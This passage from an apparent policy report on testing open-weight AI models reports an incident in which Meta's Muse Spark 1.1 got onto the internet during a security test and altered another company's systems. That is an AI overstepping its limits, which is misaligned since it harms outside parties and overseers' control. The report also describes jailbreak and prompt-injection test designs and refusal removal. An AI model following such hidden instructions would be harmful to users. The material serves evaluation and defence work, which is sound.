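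But the new questions might be harder, a possibility that made GLM-5.2's poor result on CAISI's non-public software test hard to interpret. Open models provide an unusually good check because a model that testers downloaded before anyone wrote either set of questions can't have trained on them. If several such models score the same on both sets, the sets are about equally hard, and a leak becomes the best explanation for the gap between the new model's scores.

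Secret questions can also lose their value without leaking, because developers can use the scores to choose which model to promote. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading developer had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. If 27 equally good models take a test with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. A partnership should limit how often anyone can submit versions of the same model, and retest the highest-scoring version on new questions before publishing its score.

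Too much secrecy can hide a bad test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI companies and found that outsiders knew very little about the quality of most biology tests whose details were not public. A wrong answer key could go unnoticed for years if only five people can read it. For restricted tests, the partners could replace a fifth of the questions each year and publish the old ones so that outsiders can look for errors. They can't publish hazardous questions, but they can ask vetted experts from outside the team to check those questions and publish the number found faulty.

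## Testing jointly across institutions and with the public

When several institutions run the same test, they can see how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the people testing it. This costs more than using one well-equipped laboratory, which could run most of the tests a partnership needs. Members of the public notice harms that professional testers didn't think to look for.

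### How several institutions run one test

The partners first agree on the questions and on what counts as a pass. Then they need to agree on the model, numerical precision, temperature, token limits and prompts. If the weights are public, everyone can download the same file and compare its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does.

Ten government bodies that test AI give their advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They say testers should always grade answers by the same criteria, but can use different prompts for different models when the aim is to find the best each model can do. They also recommend checking automated grades against human judgment on a representative sample.

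Before the full test, each institution runs a small pilot on the same questions. Once the pilot scores agree, the partners can divide the work by language, risk or setting. Two institutions should still run some of the same questions, because otherwise one laboratory's error will look like a real result for the language it tested. Where scores differ or graders disagree, the partners read the individual answers together to find out why.

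The network's guidance covers only question-and-answer tests that software can grade. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of agents and of how much a model helps people, which would provide most of the information a partnership for open models wants. The network's joint exercises are more useful to such a partnership because they included some of these harder tests.

### Three institutes test one model

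The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

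Just before the founding meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open-weight model. They used public benchmarks that they thought were probably too easy to tell strong models apart (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They accepted this because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model. They met weekly and recorded every choice.

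| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2%, at first 89.9% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics test, Singapore's first score was more than 6 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits and to the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text. After they corrected these problems, the gap almost disappeared.

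The Americans had spent more time tuning their prompt for the reading test, and scored 9 points higher than the British. This difference was not a mistake. Partners should correct differences caused by mistakes and report ones like this, which they can do only if they keep both the code and the individual answers.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

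### Ten languages and two graders

In the network's second exercise, nine members, led by Singapore, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The network presented the first results in Paris in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

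The members produced over 6,000 translated prompts using human and machine translation, which native speakers checked. The complete set had 699 prompts in each language: 251 jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and nonviolent crime. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

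A third language model graded every answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language graded the answers too. By the human grades, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually slightly below those in English, and none were more than about 10 to 15% below. Jailbreaks were the most effective at getting unacceptable answers, reducing acceptable ones to around half in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Surprisingly, the models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

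The human and automated graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six languages:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Usually the model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the hair sample needed. The automated grader accepted this because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it as help with an invasion of privacy.

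In Japanese, the disagreement between graders was larger than the difference between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so automated grades alone could not have shown whether safeguards were weaker in Japanese than in English.

A partnership can correct for this without having people read everything. Suppose software accepts 800 of 1,000 answers and rejects 200. People check 100 from each group at random, and find that 15 of the accepted answers were unacceptable and 5 of the rejected ones were fine. The corrected rate is:

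0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.69

The true acceptance rate is therefore about 69%, with a margin of error of about 6 points, rather than the 80% the software reported. People have read only a fifth of the answers.

Human graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had few graders. The Cantonese graders applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations asked for something legal.

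Vij and colleagues name the two models but label the results "Model A" and "Model B", so a company that uses Gemma 2 can't tell which results apply to it. They also describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion weights, but the versions of Mistral Large that its developer published in 2024 have 123 billion, so it is unclear which file the institutes tested. Anonymity is reasonable in an exercise about methods, but a partnership that wants people to act on its results has to name the file it tested.

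Britain led a second strand on hacking, in which Mistral Large attempted 40 tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and answered 13,000 prompts from a French one, ten times each. This time, the members agreed on prompts and software before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that, as a result, they spent much less time reconciling results than in the first exercise.

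Outside groups can join such work through a member government. Australia drew on researchers from the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and three other organizations, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

### Agents

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on hacking. The American institute, which had helped run the first exercise, is not listed as a participant, though the hacking tests used its published version of Cybench.

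For the first strand, the members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools into eight languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data. In a third group, the request was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

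A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and a smaller open-weight one passed 23%. The models in the previous exercise gave acceptable answers far more often. Not every failure was harmful, though, because in some tasks an agent also failed the test if it couldn't operate its tools. This happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and translation added to the problem when a name was translated in the task but not in the matching tool. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a score of 46% in any one language has a margin of error of about 8 points.

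Two models served as automated graders. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed the agent for starting, while some automated graders passed it because it hadn't finished. In one case, a grader did not label moving money out of stolen accounts as malicious.

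France found a way to improve the grader's instructions. The grader originally had to work out whether each task was malicious before judging what the agent did. The testers already knew which tasks were malicious because they had chosen them, so France wrote instructions that covered only the agent's behavior. It tried them on a different model as a proof of concept.

In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks called Intercode. They began with identical settings, then each varied different settings, one at a time. Success depended far more on the benchmark than on any setting. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, while a higher temperature reduced only one model's success.

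These results can save later testers money. Going from five attempts per task to ten hardly reduced the uncertainty. Doubling one model's budget on Cybench from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped, even though it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Both models' gains had levelled off before 1 million tokens. A limit of 1 million is probably too low for the models of late 2026, which can make progress on an attack for much longer.

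But one attempt per task is too few. On Intercode, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 45. The network's results on languages and fraud all come from single runs.

### The same scenarios in Korea and Singapore

After the third exercise, the Korean and Singaporean institutes looked more closely at data leaks by AI agents during ordinary office work. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the agents handled refunds, scheduled meetings and prepared records for new employees. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, making 660 runs between them.

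| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | 57% | 35% |
| B (large, open-weight) | 36% | 14% |
| C (small, open-weight) | 14% | 3% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but they reported very different percentages of fully safe runs. If a partnership had required at least half the runs to be fully safe, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. The institutes put the difference down to their test setups and the scaffolds around the models. Rankings from one laboratory may therefore hold elsewhere even when pass-or-fail results do not, and partners who want a pass mark should first agree on a common scaffold.

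The institutes gave the automated grader 5 to 15 specific conditions to check per task instead of broad questions. One condition was whether the agent had disclosed an API key, which works like a password for software. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the grader on 6% to 7% of judgments about correctness, but in both countries they disagreed on 18% of judgments about safety. The grader often counted reading sensitive data as a leak even when the agent hadn't sent the data to anyone.

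The institutes also recorded how often a safety condition never came into play, for example because the agent failed to write the email in which it could have leaked information. In Korea, this happened with 82% of the conditions for Model C, so its safety score there rests on only 47 judgments. A test of a weak variant should always report this figure, since otherwise a model that fails at its tasks can appear cautious.

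The network has since turned to guidance. Its members met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026. They will pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Most of these exercises focused on testing methods, but in July 2026 UK AISI and the American institute, CAISI, jointly assessed a particular model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, before its weights were published. Moonshot had launched K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes published their assessment on July 23 and updated it on August 12.

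The institutes ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and tries to build a working attack. Partial progress earns credit. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models, a figure that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* takes from the institutes' charts.

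The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in an average of 20.

The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack that UK AISI also used on GLM-5.2. Over ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack once. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten.

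One success in ten attempts says little about how often K3 would succeed in the long run. The usual 95% range runs from the rate at which one or more successes would be a surprise to the rate at which one or fewer would be. If p is the true success rate, the two ends solve these equations:

lower end: 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

upper end: (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

An attacker would probably succeed within two tries at the upper end of the range, but would need more than 270 for an even chance of success at the lower end. A hundred attempts with ten successes would have narrowed the range to 5–18%. The average step is better evidence that K3 trailed the leaders, because it uses all ten attempts, not just the one that finished.

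The single success proves that K3 could carry out the attack. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They added that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it contained a deliberately built route for the attack.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, while the American models were tested without their usual system-level safeguards. K3 was therefore more useful to an ordinary criminal than its rank suggests.

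The assessment doesn't record which institute ran which test, or whether either repeated the other's work. That makes the joint result less reassuring, because the Korean and Singaporean figures show how much a second full run can change the results. Even with only a week available, the institutes could have repeated a few attempts in both countries and published both sets.

Moonshot did later release the weights, under a license of its own, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes.

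### What public events have found

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, attacked chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. There were 2,244 participants, according to the organizers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They included 220 students from 18 states, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

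The participants made 2,702 submissions. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76% of those showing faulty mathematics, 61% of those with false geography and 45% of those with false legal information. People found it much harder to make the chatbots break their own rules. These percentages aren't error rates, because people submitted only conversations they thought had worked. A chatbot that got one sum in a thousand wrong could still have a high acceptance rate.

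OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* excerpts the organizers' later report, which describes the event as a test of closed models. Participants could only type prompts, so the event revealed nothing about fine-tuned variants.

The next year's event was closer to what a partnership for open models would need. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), people in 2023 looked for single prompts that worked, while in 2024 they practiced reporting flaws in one model. The model was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and filed 200 reports, for which the organizers paid $7,400.

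To win money, participants had to show that OLMo systematically failed to behave as documented. Most began by submitting single jailbreaks, which might have been flukes. The judges then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a general failure. By the end of the first day, the judges had received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer, who had relied heavily on jailbreaks, was frustrated by this restriction but learned to demonstrate general failures and won $2,350 in total.

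While handling the reports, the judges found a fault in their own setup. OLMo came with WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests. The organizers had configured WildGuard to instruct OLMo to refuse, although the filter could have blocked the answer outright. This made jailbreaks easier. Testers who examined only the weights would not have found the problem.

At a third event, in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST program. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Since NIST has not published the report, outsiders cannot check how the researchers counted these failures, how serious they were or whether the developers fixed them. The claim that political pressure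 prevented publication also rests on press accounts.

### NIST's three levels of testing

That program was Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests complete applications at three levels. In model testing, NIST sends the application a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, testers try to break the application's rules. In field testing, ordinary people use it for everyday purposes. NIST expects field testing to show what content people encounter and who benefits or suffers from it.

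Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Discussing a television series without revealing the ending, for example, stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing places.

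NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

| Level | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task. The level of testing that produced the worst score differed from column to column. Red-teamers exposed the most risk in the travel planner, ordinary users in the television guide, and fixed prompts in the meal planner. Three examples can't establish a rule, but a partnership that skipped any one level would have underestimated the risk in one of these applications.

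The substitutes let members of the public test safeguards without seeing anything dangerous, and a partnership could adopt this approach immediately. They are a weaker guide to how well models protect dangerous information, because developers train models extensively to withhold weapons information but barely train them to withhold the ending of a television series. Grading was difficult even with the substitutes, and in one set of 741 judgments on whether an application had broken its rules, annotators could not decide in 111. ARIA also gets access to applications through their operators, so it doesn't cover the variants that people run at home.

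### Who decides what counts as harm

Critics of public red-teaming accept that it finds faults but object to how it divides roles. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Participants supply the labor, while organizers and developers choose the system, define misbehavior and decide what to do with the results. The public also joins only after the developer has built the model.

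The DEF CON events give this criticism some support. In 2023, organizers wrote the challenges, including one to make a chatbot claim to be a licensed therapist. In 2024, researchers from OLMo's developer sat on the panel that decided which answers were harmful, and McGregor and colleagues admit that some of its decisions depended on culture and law. The prize money came to about $15 per participant, and almost a third of it went to the security engineer.

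The organizers answer that developers can't foresee what millions of users will do, so outsiders have to take part. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and helped organize the 2023 event, told CyberScoop that the aim was to tackle "the complexity of the interaction of this technology with human beings". People from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google helped write the report on that event, in which participants attacked models from companies including Cohere and Google. They say they did the analysis independently and sent it to companies, government and civil society for review. Singh and colleagues themselves grant that such events teach people how these systems fail.

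This is a good defense of holding the events, but it doesn't address the complaint about who decides. Some organizers have begun to involve a wider range of people. In November 2024, Singapore's media regulator and Humane Intelligence held a challenge on harms specific to particular cultures. According to the University of Tokyo's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2024), they did so because most red-teaming had been Western.

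Open weights give the public more control over testing than any invitation to join an institution's tests could, because disability groups or farmers' unions can test a downloaded model against their own definitions of harm. A partnership could lend these groups hardware and staff while leaving the definitions to them.

### Dividing the questions

Experts should decide how to test whether a model can break into a network, help someone work with a pathogen or withstand tampering. The answers don't depend on anyone's values, and untrained members of the public would raise many false alarms and create some real danger. Experts should also handle the statistics, including how many attempts are needed to support a claim.

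People who would suffer a harm are better judges of whether an answer causes it. Someone who has fled a violent partner, for example, knows which details reveal an address. The language exercise found that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid blunt refusals because they would seem impolite, so a grader who doesn't know the culture may mistake a polite refusal for agreement to the request.

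Tests for fraud, privacy and abusive imagery need both engineers and people who deal with these harms. Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the network's third exercise, including phishing and impersonation. A partnership could go further and test models on phone scams in Kiswahili. People who have lost money to such scams, and the staff who take their complaints, would write the scenarios and the pass criteria. Engineers would run each scenario several times on the original model and its popular variants. Two Kiswahili speakers from the group that wrote the scenarios would then be paid to grade a random sample of the answers, without seeing the automated grades or each other's.

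If the two speakers often disagree, the partners should revise the criteria with the people who wrote them before testing any more variants. If the speakers agree with each other but not with the software, the partners can use the sample to correct the automated score.

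## Publishing results and acting on them

After a joint test, the partners have to publish their findings in enough detail for others to check, and get them to people who can act on them. For a closed model, the main recipient is the developer. The developer of an openly available model can't correct the copies people already have, so hosting sites, buyers, defenders and lawmakers matter more.

### What a report should contain

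Suppose testers find that a fine-tuned copy of an open model sometimes breaks into a simulated company network. Their report would need roughly these entries:

| Entry | Example | What it lets readers do |
|---|---|---|
| File | Name, checksum, parent model, 8-bit precision | Test the same model |
| Setup | Host, prompt, scaffold, temperature, limit of 10 million tokens per attempt | Trace differences between two laboratories' scores |
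| Safeguards | Testers removed the trained refusals and used no filter | Judge whether ordinary users would get the same help |
| Result | 3 successes in 50 attempts, or 6% (95% range 1–17%) | See how much could be luck |
| Comparison | Best earlier open model: 0 in 50 (95% range 0–7%) | Estimate what the release added |
| Effort | Two engineers, three weeks, $8,000 of computing | Decide which attackers could do the same |
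| Known gaps | No defenders on the network; only one scaffold | Avoid applying the result too widely |
| Testers | An audit card with their names, funders and ties to the developer | Look for conflicts of interest |

In this example, the two ranges overlap. The testers have shown that the new model can carry out the attack, but not that it does so more often than the earlier one. A report that gave only "6% against 0%" would mislead most readers.

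The partners can withhold questions they want to reuse, the text of dangerous answers, and the data and settings that made a model more dangerous. They should say what kind of material they withheld and why, so that vetted outsiders can ask to see it. Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous science of open-model risk depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

A pass mark is sometimes worth keeping secret too, because a developer who knows it can train a model to score just below it. The partners can still prove that they didn't change it. Before the test, they write the mark in a document, add a long string of random characters, and publish the document's checksum. When they release the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the checksum. The random characters stop people from finding the mark early by calculating a checksum for every possible percentage.

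### When to publish

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. The wait protects users because most of them will install the fix. A developer can fix an open-weight model too, but attackers will keep the old version, so waiting protects fewer people.

The argument for publishing promptly is that companies can't stop using a faulty model until they know about the fault, and attackers may discover it anyway. But publication also helps attackers, which is an argument for delay. Criminals can use even a bare score to choose which model to download, and they can copy the method from a full account of how testers removed a safeguard.

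The decision to delay publishing a result should depend on whether anyone can use the extra time. Before the weights are public, the developer can use that time to change or postpone the release. If a model has found a security flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can write a patch. If a popular variant contains malicious code, a hosting site may need a day to take it down.

If testers find an inexpensive way to remove refusals from a model that millions of people have already downloaded, nobody can fix those copies by delaying publication. The partners should publish the finding at once and withhold only the instructions for reproducing it. Whenever they do delay publication, they should set the end date at the start, because a review without a deadline makes it easy to bury a result.

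### Releasing a model in stages

A developer has the most options before it publishes the weights. In a staged release, it first gives access to a few testers, then to customers through its own servers, and publishes the weights last. Casper and colleagues explain that this lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans for safeguards or the release.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published a plan for releasing models in stages, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to SmarterX, access starts on monitored servers and widens only when the evidence supports it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiered release, with a model opened only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced.

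OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes between February and November. In the meantime, researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda. OpenAI published the largest version anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Releasing the model in stages allowed time for a relevant finding, but OpenAI had not said in advance what finding would stop the release.

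When testing happens shortly before release, developers have few ways to act on the results. In the 12 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, it could have added refusals, which anyone could later remove, but it could not have retrained the model on filtered data. A developer that learns of a serious problem this late can realistically only postpone the release, publish a smaller model, or keep the model on its own servers. Developers who want more options need to start testing during training.

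Watching customers use a hosted model also reveals little about what people will do once they can alter it, so some testers need permission to fine-tune the model during the interval.

OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss is the clearest case of a developer testing for such changes before deciding on a release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the decision relied on OpenAI's own framework and a standard that can shift, with no external oversight. METR reviewed the work but could not stop the release. Transformer adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. A competitor's release can therefore soon undo much of the effect of a careful developer's restraint.

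### Sites that host models

A hosting site can remove a file, warn users about it or restrict who may download it. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum. The site was responding to public criticism rather than a shared test result, and people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

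A host needs test results for the specific file to act fairly. Malicious code in one variant justifies removing that variant, but not the thousands of others built from the same base model. A finding that a base model is good at hacking is harder to act on, because defenders can use the same ability. A cloud company that runs the model for customers could respond by adding a filter and watching for attacks.

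Hosts have more influence over very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. But users can move to a host in another country, and they can run a small image model without a host once they have downloaded it.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Such a rule would give hosts a strong reason to read test results. But no test can justify that guarantee, so cautious hosts would probably drop every Chinese model, including those that tested well.

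### Companies and agencies that choose a model

Buyers have different questions from people who study attackers. A company that uses a model for customer service will leave the model's safeguards on, and wants to know whether it leaks data, writes insecure code or obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. A buyer could respond by choosing another model or by denying a vulnerable one access to payments and customer records.

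Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, are examples of such buyers. The Republican chairs of two House committees spent seven months examining their use of Chinese open-weight models and reported in November 2026. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, concludes that the models' low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance attracted the companies.

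The chairmen also point out that a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product without disclosing where the model came from. The product's buyers then can't look up the model's test results. A company or agency could avoid this by requiring suppliers to name the base model and give the checksum of the exact file they use.

### Defenders preparing for new attacks

Defenders can act on a test result even when nobody can change the model. A test of a closed model gives them some warning, because UK AISI estimates that open models will reach the same hacking ability four to seven months later. In that time, a hospital or bank can install overdue patches, disconnect old machines from the internet and rehearse its response to an attack.

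Recent attacks in South Korea show why they should start early. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House chairmen, citing public reports, write that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been well behind the strongest open model in UK AISI's July tests, so a defender who prepared only for the highest-scoring model would have prepared for the wrong one.

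Small organizations will need help to use such warnings. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. A partnership could send its hacking results to this clearinghouse before publishing them.

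### The US testing framework

The same order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary system for testing models' hacking abilities before release. The order requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

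The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. That distinction came with the framework, which officials finished by their deadline at the start of August and presented to companies at the White House on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day, citing several people with knowledge of the meetings, that the framework defines covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exclusion, citing three people familiar with the policy.

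These accounts rely on anonymous sources because the White House has kept the document secret. Axios later reported that companies at the meeting were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so even they are partly relying on memory. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others on September 9 in asking Trump to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." He is right to distinguish the two, because keeping the questions secret is what protects the test, and hiding the rules as well only prevents developers from preparing for them.

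Mitchell also reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models later. The administration has not announced such a change.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is a separate set of voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their frontier models during training and use, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. In December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month.

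Mascellino's account includes no exemption for open weights, so the accord may cover frontier models that signatories such as Meta and Nvidia publish. It would still miss most of the leading open models, because no Chinese company signed it and neither did Amazon, which released the strongest American open-weight model in December. A company also can't monitor a model in use once other people run it on their own machines.

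### Should the framework cover open models?

Supporters of the exclusion argue that testing duties would burden American developers without reaching Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which matters much less to a developer in Beijing.

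The burden on developers could be real. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight developers already struggle to raise money because investors expect less profit from a model that anyone can download for free. In July, 25 large companies signed Nvidia's letter in favor of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It concedes that nobody controls weights after their release, but opposes prohibition and argues that defenders need open models too.

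*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) agrees that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company made a mistake, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the framework as reported, the government could review version 1.1, which Meta can still switch off, but not version 1.2, which Meta could not switch off once its weights were public.

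The exclusion could also backfire by helping Chinese open-source companies, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, and thought the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

Testers can remove an open model's refusals first and then test what it can do. The framework's benchmark would suit this kind of test well because it measures hacking ability. This approach answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training a new model on their answers. That reply is weak because the operator of a closed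 model can at least watch for such attempts and stop them.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. The technology writer Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on American cloud servers, which US law can reach. A ban would therefore reduce casual misuse and keep a dangerous model out of ordinary products, but it would do little to stop a determined group, which needs only one copy.

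CAISI already examines some open models. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI before Moonshot released the weights. But under the framework, open models don't get the classified benchmark or the 30 days of early access, and hospitals and banks don't get the warning these could provide.

The government could recover much of this without placing a duty on anyone. It could download each leading open model on the day of its release, run the classified benchmark on it and warn defenders of the result. This would cover Chinese and American models equally. The government could also offer American open-weight developers the same voluntary early review that developers of closed models get. A Chinese developer might still decline early review, and defenders would then get the test results only after the model's release.

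### Legal protection in return for open releases

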